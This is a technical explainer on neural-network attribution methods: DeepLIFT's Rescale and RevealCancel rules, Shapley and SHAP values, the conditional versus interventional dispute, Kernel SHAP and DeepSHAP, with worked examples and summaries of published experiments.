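A unit in a real network may have hundreds of inputs, and averaging over every order of adding them would be far too slow. RevealCancel puts the positive and negative contributions into two groups, so it needs only two orders. Within each group, it divides the credit in proportion to each input's term in the sum.

Suppose three inputs add 4, 2 and −3 to a ReLU whose reference point is 0. The positive group adds 6, which raises the output by 6 if it is added before the negative group and by 3 if it is added after. Its score is the average, 4.5, and the negative group's score, calculated the same way, is −1.5. The table compares the resulting scores with Shapley values, which average each input's effect over all six orders of adding the three inputs separately. The next section explains Shapley values.

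| Term in the sum | Rescale | RevealCancel | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| −3 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.83 |

RevealCancel comes much closer than Rescale, but it isn't exact. Its grouping ignores differences in how individual members of one group interact with the other. It also can't detect interactions between inputs of the same sign, such as when two inputs cross a threshold only together.

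In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) distinguish the rules by which credit each one computes exactly. Rescale computes the exact credit for the nonlinearity's single input z, and RevealCancel computes it for the two groups that make up z. Both then pass the credit further down in linear proportion, which is an approximation. Chen and colleagues note that RevealCancel requires more computation, and they propose a variant that groups the inputs differently, which the section on DeepSHAP covers.

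One drawback of RevealCancel is that the backward pass needs separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts of every unit's difference from its reference. At a weighted sum, the sign of wᵢ·Δxᵢ determines whether both parts of an input's difference go into the positive or the negative group. If a hidden unit has parts of +2 and −2, its total difference is zero. A multiplier of zero would erase the contributions of the inputs that produced the two parts, so Shrikumar and colleagues send half of the unit's weight to each group in the next layer.

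### When Rescale is the better choice

RevealCancel can also assign scores to cancellations that don't matter. Suppose the sum entering a ReLU is −2 at the reference, and the actual input changes it by +3 and −2. The sum becomes −1, so the ReLU is off in both cases and Rescale gives every input a score of 0. RevealCancel averages each part's effect over the two orders in which the parts can be added. If the positive part comes first, it raises the sum to 1 and switches the ReLU on, and the negative part then switches it off again. In the other order, neither part changes the output. The positive part therefore scores +0.5 and the negative part −0.5.

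Whether these scores are useful depends on what the unit does, which the formulas can't determine. If the negative input is evidence that outweighs the positive input, a user may well want to see both. If the unit detects a pattern and anything below its threshold is noise, Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale because it assigns nothing to a detector that stays off.

### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on two tasks. For the first, they trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a softmax output, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The reference was an all-zero image, which matches the background of the digits.

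In the test, the researchers tried to change one digit into another by erasing up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), choosing those whose scores for the original digit most exceeded their scores for the target digit. They then measured how far the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two digits' probabilities) shifted towards the target. They did this for 1,000 test images of the original digit.

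RevealCancel produced larger shifts than the other backpropagation methods, and replacing it with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradient signals at each ReLU, separated the two digits poorly. Integrated gradients did about as well as plain gradient×input, and averaging over ten points instead of five made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues inferred from this that saturation and thresholding are uncommon on MNIST.

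If saturation was rare, repairing it can't explain much of RevealCancel's lead, and the separate treatment of positive and negative inputs is the more likely cause. However, the evidence comes from one small network and from the method's inventors.

The second task used simulated DNA. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short DNA patterns called motifs, and biologists want to know which motifs a trained network relies on. The researchers generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. A single network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was present, and whether TAL1 was present. The reference input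 used each letter's background frequency at every position.

For each test sequence, the researchers found the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the scores inside each stretch. A good method should give TAL1 a high score on the TAL1 task and a low score on the GATA1 task. On the task that needs both motifs, it should give both high scores, and each should score higher when the other is also present. Stronger matches should also score higher than weaker ones.

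| Method | Result on the DNA tasks |
|---|---|
| Gradient×input | Sometimes missed TAL1 on the "both" task; scores jumped suddenly at a certain match strength |
| Guided backpropagation×input | Credited TAL1 on the GATA1 task; showed no cooperation between the motifs |
| Integrated gradients | Sometimes missed TAL1 on the "both" task |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale on all layers | Sometimes missed TAL1 on the "both" task |
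| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel on all layers | Missed no strong TAL1 match, but gave noisier scores |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale on convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer | Found both motifs with less noise |

A miss here means that a strong TAL1 match, in a sequence containing both motifs, received a total score of zero or less. The "both" task has the same logic as the minimum, so Rescale is likely to credit one motif and overlook the other. The sudden jump in gradient×input is the thresholding problem from the first section, which affected this network even though it seemed rare on MNIST.

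Mixing the rules worked best on DNA, which Shrikumar and colleagues attribute to the layers' different roles. The convolutional layers probably act as motif detectors, and the input to a detector that doesn't fire may be only noise, which Rescale ignores. The fully connected layer combines evidence about the two motifs, and there RevealCancel keeps either one from being overlooked. On MNIST, by contrast, using RevealCancel on every layer gave the best results. The experiments therefore support choosing a rule for each layer, but they don't provide a general way to choose it in advance. The simulation is also a limited test, because the researchers knew which motifs determined the labels but could only assume that the network used them as intended.

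### Which software offers RevealCancel

The inventors' code, from kundajelab, implements both rules. It has a setting that applies RevealCancel to all layers, as in the MNIST experiment, and a genomics setting that uses the mix of rules that worked best on DNA. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) describes this mix as the default in version 0.6.6 and cautions that RevealCancel "comes with its own complexities". The code is now old. The developers tested it with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14, and the software index Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to April 2022.

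Most other implementations of DeepLIFT offer only Rescale. According to the documentation in Captum's source code, RevealCancel will be supported in "later releases", but Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* still lists only Rescale, even for the version of DeepLIFT that averages over many references. DeepExplain (the library by Ancona and colleagues) and DeepExplainer (the SHAP library's implementation of DeepSHAP) also lack RevealCancel, according to kundajelab. In genomics, where the mixed rule did best, tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* describes DeepLIFT as a "rescale" correction to the gradient.

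kundajelab gives a technical reason for the gap: RevealCancel is hard to add by overriding a framework's gradients. The rule needs the positive and negative terms that made up a nonlinearity's input, and the preceding layer has already added those together.

The main exception is innsight, an R package by Koenen and Wright. Its DeepLIFT function uses Rescale by default, and users can select RevealCancel by setting one argument. The package's *DeepSHAP* documentation lists the same two options. innsight accepts models from several R libraries, and version 0.3.2 is available from CRAN, the main archive of R software (*Package {innsight}*).

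Captum handles the minimum correctly when a model calls PyTorch's built-in minimum function on two varying inputs. It averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed, so at (3, 1) each gets 0.5. If the model instead computes i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), Captum applies Rescale to the ReLU and assigns 0 to i₁ and 1 to i₂, even though the two models always produce the same output.

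## What SHAP values are

SHAP only defines a type of score, and many algorithms compute or approximate it. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) count 24 methods that produce scores of this type. Fifteen treat the model as a black box and need only its outputs on altered inputs. Two work only on linear models, two only on decision trees and five only on deep networks. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP are among the five for deep networks and use backpropagation, but most of the 24 methods do not.

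### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. A function v gives the payoff v(S) for every group S of players. Suppose a firm would earn 4 with Ann alone, 2 with Ben alone, and 10 with both. Ann's contribution depends on whether Ben is already there, so the Shapley value averages her contribution over the orders in which they could arrive.

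| Order of arrival | Ann adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Ben | 4 | 6 |
| Ben, then Ann | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The two shares add up to 10. Ann and Ben earn 4 more together than they would separately, and each gets half of this surplus on top of what they would earn alone. RevealCancel does the same calculation at a single nonlinearity, with the positive and negative parts of its input as the two players.

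For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution, the amount by which i raises the payoff of S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, for example, i arrives first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In each remaining sixth, i arrives just after one particular player. Within any single order the contributions add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty one, so their averages do too.

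### Turning a model into a game

Chen, Covert and colleagues stress that a machine-learning model is not a game by default. It needs a value for every feature and gives no output if some are missing. SHAP turns the model into a game by making each feature a player and defining v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The SHAP values are the Shapley values of this game.

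The absent features have to be replaced with something. An older method for linear regression avoids this by training a new model on every subset of features, but its scores then describe many models instead of one. Methods that keep the model fixed replace the absent features in three main ways, each of which has several names.

| What fills in for the absent features | v(S) | Names |
|---|---|---|
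| The values in one reference x′ | f(x_S, x′_rest) | Baseline |
| Values from the data, whatever the known features are | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | Interventional, marginal, random baseline |
| Values from the data that fit the known features | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Conditional, observational |

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and only the height, 190 cm, is known. The conditional version averages the model's output over the weights of people who are 190 cm tall. The interventional version averages over everyone's weights, so some of the inputs combine a height of 190 cm with an unlikely weight, such as 45 kg. The interventional version gives the same scores as running the baseline version once for each reference in a background set and averaging the results.

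Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional expectation. They introduce the interventional expectation as an approximation, which is exact if the features are independent of each other. Most software uses this approximation. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that popular algorithms such as Kernel SHAP typically compute interventional values.

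### Two correlated features

The difference matters when features are correlated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme example with two features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Its output on the input (1, 1) is 1, and its average output is 0.5.

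| Known features | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Score of x₂** | 0.25 | 0 |

Only the third row differs. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must be 1 too, so the conditional expectation rises to 1 and x₂ gets half the credit. In the interventional version, x₁ keeps varying as it does in the data, and x₂ gets no credit. Both sets of scores add up to 0.5, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

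Weaker correlations have a smaller effect. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulate the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ on normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. On the input (1, 1, 1), the interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional scores are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the scores of the two correlated features both approach 2.5.

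### Additive explanations and the uniqueness theorem

Why use Shapley values at all? Lundberg and Lee argue from a general form that many explanation methods share. Give each feature a switch zᵢ that is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. An additive explanation is then a simple model of the original model:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ.

Here φ₀ is the explanation's output with every feature absent, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. DeepLIFT has this form. Turning a switch off sets the feature to its reference value, and φ₀ is the network's output on the reference input. LIME, a widely used black-box method, also has this form. It switches off random sets of features, for example by replacing patches of an image with the average of neighbouring pixels, and records the model's outputs. It then fits g to these outputs by a regression that gives more weight to samples close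 to the original input. The other members of the class are layer-wise relevance propagation and three earlier methods that used Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee then ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy, which is completeness under another name.
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the input being explained gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every set of other features, its score must not fall.

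Missingness is mostly a formality, and all the methods in the class satisfy it. Consistency is harder to satisfy because it implies that a feature with the same marginal contributions in two models must get the same score in both. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule violates this. For example, the minimum of two inputs from the previous section, i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), and a second network, ReLU(i₁/3 + i₂ − 1), both output 1 on the input (3, 1). Both output 0 if either or both inputs are set to a reference value of zero. The two networks therefore define the same game, and the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 in each. The Rescale rule gives 0 and 1 for the first network but 0.5 and 0.5 for the second.

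According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties. The theorem adapts a result that the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985. As *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) restates Young's result, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Efficiency corresponds to local accuracy, and strong monotonicity corresponds to consistency. Symmetry requires equal scores for players who make equal contributions to every group. Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry because they believed consistency made it redundant.

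That was a mistake. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample in which a method uses one fixed order of the features for every model and scores each feature by what it adds in that order. The scores add up to the right total, and they are consistent because each is a single marginal contribution. But for the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with features that are nearly always 0 in the data, the last feature gets almost all the credit, while the Shapley values are about a third each. A bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, fully proves the theorem with symmetry restored. Requiring symmetry is a minor restriction in practice, since hardly anyone would want a method that favours a feature for its place in a list.

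### The dispute over absent features

Even the corrected theorem leaves a larger gap. It identifies a unique set of scores for any game with given payoffs v(S), but it doesn't determine which game to use. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result meaningless for explanation, given how many games researchers have used and how much the scores differ. In their view the axioms should hold for the model f, and the conditional version guarantees them only for v. In the example above, the model ignores the second feature, yet the feature gets credit. This violates no Shapley axiom, because knowing the feature changes the expected output, so it is not a dummy player in the conditional game.

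Sundararajan and Najmi checked this on real data, with a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. Conditional scores computed from the training data were nonzero even for the seven unused features. They also found that when each of the input's feature values is unique in the dataset, as often happens with continuous measurements, knowing any one feature leaves the input itself as the only matching example. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so after averaging over orders, every feature has the same score. Averaging over similar examples instead of exact matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar an example must be to be included. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the baseline version, and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms stated for the model itself.

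Janzing and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of causation. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers entered into the program. A person's height and weight are linked in the world, but changing the height field in the program doesn't change the weight field. They therefore measure an input's effect on the output by setting that input and letting the others vary as they normally do, which gives the interventional expectation. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut computes the right quantity, and researchers who try to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates make it worse.

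Their experiments add less than their argument does. They tested linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its difference from the mean, and found larger errors for conditional scores than for interventional ones. But that formula is exactly the interventional score of a linear model, so they had already assumed that interventional scores are correct.

The inventors of SHAP replied together with Chen, Janizek and colleagues that the right choice depends on the purpose. Interventional scores are "true to the model" and conditional ones "true to the data". They illustrate each with an experiment:

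- **Loans.** They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is the change in log-odds that setting the feature to its average would undo.
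- **Genes.** They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real measurements from leukaemia patients, and fitted a sparse linear model. Such a model tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group. Ranking by conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because it also credited the genes the model had passed over.

The gene result is the better evidence for conditional scores, but in the same paper, interventional scores did about as well with far less computation once the researchers switched to a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes.

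Credit for an unused feature can also be useful in an audit. A lender might remove a protected characteristic from its model and still rely on it through a correlated stand-in such as a postcode. Conditional scores can reveal this, whereas interventional scores give the removed characteristic exactly zero. But conditional scores could also lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a feature that is not among its inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received conditional credit because it was correlated with the inputs.

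Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticize both versions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They object that duplicating a feature changes the scores in the conditional version. Suppose the expected output rises by 1 only when features A and B are both known, so each scores 1/2. If we add C, an exact copy of B, then A completes the pair whenever it doesn't come first, which is in two thirds of the orders. Its score rises to 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The predictions haven't changed, but A now looks four times as important as B.

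A different weakness of the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. If a dataset includes a third feature that is always the product of the first two, replacing it independently breaks that relation, and training did not determine the model's output on such inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminate when given real applicants' data but not when given the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

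A third camp accounts for causal links between the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes that setting one feature should also shift the features it causes in the real world. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that this is hard to apply because nobody knows the causal graph for most datasets.

The term "SHAP values" still has no settled meaning in 2026. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional version as dominant, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that widely used software now defaults to it. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, and packages such as *shapr* (2025) are built to compute it. A study that reports "SHAP values" without naming the game therefore omits the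 choice that Sarpong and Commey consider often the most consequential.

The interventional or baseline version of SHAP values seems better suited to explaining what a given network computes, which is also DeepLIFT's purpose. It never credits an input that the network ignores, and like DeepLIFT, it makes comparisons with a reference. Its main drawback is that it depends on unrealistic inputs. DeepLIFT only partly avoids this problem, since a reference can be unrealistic too.

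### Kernel SHAP and the cost of exact values

With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, because each feature is either in or out, and the Shapley formula uses the payoff of every subset. Ten features require 1,024 payoffs, 20 require about a million and 30 more than a billion. The colour image in the first section has about 150,000 input values, so the number of subsets has more than 45,000 digits. The interventional version also requires running the model once per reference for each subset.

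The structure of some models makes exact scores easier to compute. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, the interventional score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), and fast exact methods exist for decision trees. For several kinds of neural network, however, Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact computation is intractable in general, even with a single reference. They also find that for a single decision tree, on the distribution given by a finite dataset, interventional scores can be computed in polynomial time but computing conditional scores is NP-hard.

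Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's black-box estimator. It starts from LIME's regression, whose weights its inventors had chosen by rule of thumb, and asks which weights would make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The answer for a subset with s of the n features present is

weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, each subset of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and each pair gets 1/8. Nearly empty and nearly full subsets count most. For the empty and full subsets the weight is infinite, which forces g to match the model exactly at both ends and so guarantees completeness.

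In practice the method runs as follows:

1. Draw a sample of subsets, with those of high weight more likely.
2. For each subset, keep its features at their actual values and fill in the others from each member of the background set.
3. Run the model on these mixed inputs and average the outputs to estimate v(S).
4. Fit the additive formula to the estimates by weighted least squares, and read off the coefficients.

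The example of Ann and Ben shows why a regression can return an average over orders. Ann alone and Ben alone have equal weight in the regression, so Ann's coefficient should be as close as possible to 4 and Ben's to 2, but the two must sum to 10. The squared error is smallest when both are raised by the same amount, 2, which gives the Shapley values, 6 and 4.

Because Kernel SHAP samples subsets, its scores vary somewhat from run to run. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than an earlier sampling method to reach similar accuracy, particularly when they added a penalty that favours sparse scores. LIME's scores could differ substantially from the Shapley values. Unlike Kernel SHAP, which treats the model as a black box, DeepSHAP uses the network's structure to approximate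 the values faster.

### The 2017 user studies

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values agree with human judgement. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They explained a simple scoring rule to the participants and asked them to divide the credit for one outcome.

In the first study, 30 people explained a sickness score of 2 for a patient with both fever and cough. The score was 5 for a patient with only one of these symptoms and 0 for a patient with neither. Whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the other then subtracts 3, so averaging over both orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1.

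In the second study, 52 people read a story about three men who together earned $1 for each question their best scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4, so they split it equally, and only the first man could have earned the last dollar. The original DeepLIFT code used a gradient for maximum functions, which would give the first man all $5.

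The researchers report much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, but their evidence is limited. They plot only the most common answer in each group, not how many people gave it. The sickness example can't single out Shapley values, because any complete method that treats the two symptoms alike must also give 1 and 1. The story of the three men is more informative because people could have chosen an obvious alternative, giving all the credit to the winner. But dividing the $5 in proportion to correct answers would give $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which is close to the Shapley split.

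At most, then, the studies are evidence that people find Shapley's way of sharing joint credit natural in small games whose rules they know. Nobody knows the rules of a large network in that sense, and a method that matches people's intuitions about fairness may not help them predict or correct a model. Absence also had an obvious meaning in the studies' stories, either no fever or no correct answers. A pixel or a blood pressure reading has no such obvious value when absent, so the studies don't help decide whether to fill in absent features conditionally or interventionally.

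## DeepSHAP: estimating SHAP values by backpropagation

A deep network usually has too many features to compute exact SHAP values, but most of its parts are simple. DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, computes Shapley values for one small part at a time and uses DeepLIFT's chain rule to combine them into estimates of the whole network's SHAP values. The method changed in 2019, so the name now refers to two procedures that can give different scores.

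### Shapley values for the parts of a network

DeepSHAP treats each component of the network as a small game whose players are the component's inputs. It divides each input's Shapley value by that input's difference from the reference to get a multiplier, then combines the multipliers in a backward pass, as DeepLIFT does.

Lundberg and Lee name three kinds of component whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. Two of them are weighted sums, where the inputs don't interact, and nonlinearities with one input, where there is only one player. For these two, the Shapley values give the same multipliers as DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules. In a network built only from these two kinds, DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT with Rescale therefore give identical scores if they use the same reference.

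The third kind of component, the maximum of several inputs, does bring something new. Take the max pool from the DeepLIFT section, which receives (3, 0) on the reference and (0, 2) on the input, so that its output falls from 3 to 2. The Shapley values average over the two orders in which the units could change:

| Order | Effect of the first unit | Effect of the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| First unit changes first | 0 − 3 = −3 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
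| Second unit changes first | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Average | −2 | 1 |

The scores add up to −1, as they should. Captum's rule gives −1 and 0, which also add up to −1, but it gives the second unit no credit for keeping the maximum from falling to zero. For a pool with M inputs, checking every subset takes on the order of M·2^M steps. Lundberg and Lee sort the inputs and calculate how likely each one is to raise the maximum when the inputs are added in a random order, which takes on the order of M² steps. For a 3 by 3 pool, M² is 81 and M·2^M is 4,608.

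The 2017 paper contains little evidence about how well the combined method works. In its one experiment on a neural network, which classified handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee computed the SHAP values with Kernel SHAP instead.

### From one average reference to many references

The original DeepSHAP used a single reference, the average of the inputs in the data. Besides treating the features as independent, Lundberg and Lee assumed that the model is linear, which deep networks generally are not. A linear model's output on the average input equals its average output, so one reference would be enough.

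To see what can go wrong, let f(x) = ReLU(x), with input x = 1 and a background set containing −1 and 1.

| Reference | Output on the reference | Score of x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean reference, 0 | 0 | 1 |

SHAP values must add up to the output minus the average output, which here is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Averaging the two scores gives 0.5, but using the mean reference gives 1. That score is still complete in DeepLIFT's sense, because it equals the output minus the output at the mean reference of 0.

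In 2019, Chen and colleagues called the mean reference a problem in the original method and proved that averaging over references is the correct procedure. The proof is short. With R references, the interventional payoff of a set S is an average of single-reference payoffs:

v(S) = (1/R) Σᵣ f(x_S, r_rest).

The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts payoffs, with weights that don't depend on the reference. We can therefore apply it to each reference separately and average afterwards:

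φᵢ = (1/R) Σᵣ φᵢ(r),

where φᵢ(r) is the Shapley value of feature i with r as the only reference. The inventors of DeepLIFT had already suggested averaging over several references, but as a rule of thumb.

Chen and colleagues state their theorem for "true SHAP values", but the second step of the proof replaces the conditional expectation with the interventional one, so the proof supports DeepSHAP only as an estimator of interventional values. In their 2022 survey, Chen, Covert and colleagues knew of no method designed for deep networks that estimates conditional SHAP values. Some users still mistakenly describe DeepSHAP as approximating conditional expectations, as in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), which uses it to score individual neurons when looking for faults in a network.

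Both versions remain in use. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) says that the SHAP library currently runs one backward pass per reference and averages the results. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does the same through Captum, using 40 randomly chosen training samples as the background set, and warns that smaller sets may give unstable scores. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) uses the mean input as its reference, as in the 2017 version. A study that reports only "DeepSHAP scores" could have used either procedure.

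### Why the scores are still approximate

The averaging theorem concerns exact Shapley values. DeepSHAP replaces each φᵢ(r) with DeepLIFT's estimate, which can be wrong even for a single ReLU. Consider

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

at (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The output is 1 on the input and 0 on the reference. If either feature returns to its reference value, the output falls to 0, so both are equally necessary and their Shapley values are 0.5 each. The Rescale rule sees the sum inside the ReLU rise by 4 and the output by 1, which gives a slope of 1/4 and scores of 0.75 and 0.25. RevealCancel gives the same scores, because both features push the sum up and so fall into one group.

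This network is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that DeepSHAP is exact for linear and ReLU layers with one fixed reference. DeepSHAP is exact if the whole network is linear. It is also exact if no ReLU switches on or off across the mixtures of input and reference feature values that the Shapley formula uses, because the network then behaves linearly on all of them.

Adding references removes the error only if the errors for different references cancel, which isn't guaranteed. With (1, 0) as the reference, the sum rises by 3, so Rescale gives 2/3 and 1/3, while the exact values are again 0.5 each. Averaged over the two references, Rescale gives about 0.71 and 0.29 instead of 0.5 each. A larger background set reduces the noise from sampling references, so the scores may stabilize, but possibly at the wrong values.

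In this example, the error comes from dividing a nonlinearity's credit among the terms of the sum in proportion to their size. A second error comes from the chain rule. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, point out that Shapley values don't in general obey a chain rule, so exact values for the parts need not combine into exact values for the whole. For example, take

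h = max(x₁, x₂), y = ReLU(h + x₃ − 1)

at (1, 1, 1), with a reference of zeros. The output is 1 if x₃ is present together with at least one of the other two features, and 0 otherwise.

| Feature | Chained Shapley values | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| x₃ | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Every component in the chained calculation is exact. The ReLU requires both h and x₃, so each gets 1/2, and the maximum then splits h's share equally between x₁ and x₂. But this treats x₁ and x₂ as a single player, which arrives before x₃ in half of the orders. When they are separate players, at least one of them arrives before x₃ in two thirds of the orders, and in those orders x₃ completes the pair and gets the whole payoff.

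### A finer split of the inputs

Dividing a nonlinearity's inputs into more groups can reduce the first error. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) extends the 2019 work, and a 2021 preprint of that paper describes a family of rules that do this. A rule with K groups computes the exact Shapley value of each group and then divides that value within the group in proportion to the terms. Rescale has one group and RevealCancel has two. With one group per input, the rule would be exact for that unit, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with K.

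An option that takes less computation is to keep RevealCancel's two groups but separate them at a threshold other than zero. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a variant they call RevealCancel Mean, which, judging by its name, probably separates the terms at their average. In the example with terms of 3 and 1, the average is 2, so each term would have its own group and the scores would be exactly 0.5 and 0.5.

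They tested the variant on one function,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100),

with a reference of zeros and 100 inputs drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000. Four features have only 16 subsets, so they could compute the exact Shapley values and measure each rule's average error. The variant came much closer than Rescale and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel, at a similar cost. This is a very small test, with a single unit and equal weights. It also can't tell us anything about the error from chaining, because there is no second layer. Chen and colleagues used Rescale for most of their other experiments and called for more tests of RevealCancel.

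### Chains of different models

Many systems feed the output of one model into another. A bank might put an applicant's credit score, itself the output of a model, into its own model of default risk. If the second model is a set of decision trees, ordinary backpropagation fails, because a tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. DeepLIFT can still calculate its multipliers, because they depend only on a contribution and a difference from the reference.

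Chen, Lundberg and Lee use this in their generalised rescale rule. If the first model computes intermediate values h₁, h₂, … that feed the second, the score of an original feature j is

score of j = Σᵢ (score of hᵢ / Δhᵢ) × (contribution of j to Δhᵢ).

Each model in the chain can have its own attribution method. Tree models use an exact Shapley algorithm, linear models use the exact formula, and neural networks use the Rescale rule. If each method is complete for its own model, the final scores are complete for the whole chain, by the same argument as for DeepLIFT's layers.

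Suppose a network gives an applicant a credit score of 600 and the reference 500, and 80 points of the difference are attributed to income and 20 to low debts. A tree model then predicts the risk of default, and a 0.05 fall in that risk is attributed to the credit score. The multiplier is −0.05/100, or −0.0005 per point, so the attributions to the risk are −0.04 for income and −0.01 for low debts.

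If an intermediate value equals its reference value, the rule sets its multiplier to zero. The attributions still satisfy completeness, but features can again get no attribution when their effects cancel. An applicant with a higher income and higher debts than the reference might have the same credit score, and both features would then get zero attribution through that score.

The rule also works when the models belong to different companies. The bank computes attributions for the credit score and sends them to the company that produced it, which propagates them back to the original features without revealing its model. The companies only have to agree on a set of references. Chen, Lundberg and Lee simulated this with data on home-equity loans, using one model as a fraud score, another as a credit score and a third as the bank's own. In the bank's model, the two scores appeared very important,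 but the bank couldn't see what was behind them. Propagating the attributions back to the original features showed, for instance, that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account. The researchers had no real fraud labels, so they trained the "fraud" model to predict loan risk as well.

The last model in the chain can also be the loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is, so that the scores explain the error instead of the prediction. The 2021 preprint demonstrates this on a model that predicts deaths from health-survey data. The researchers simulated a recording mistake by converting body weight from kilograms to pounds in two of the later survey rounds. The mistake was hard to see in attributions of the predictions, which still followed roughly the same pattern as in the training data. Attributions of the loss showed that weight caused many errors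 among people who had died. They did not show this among survivors, because the model treated a higher weight as protective and the inflated values made its correct predictions more confident.

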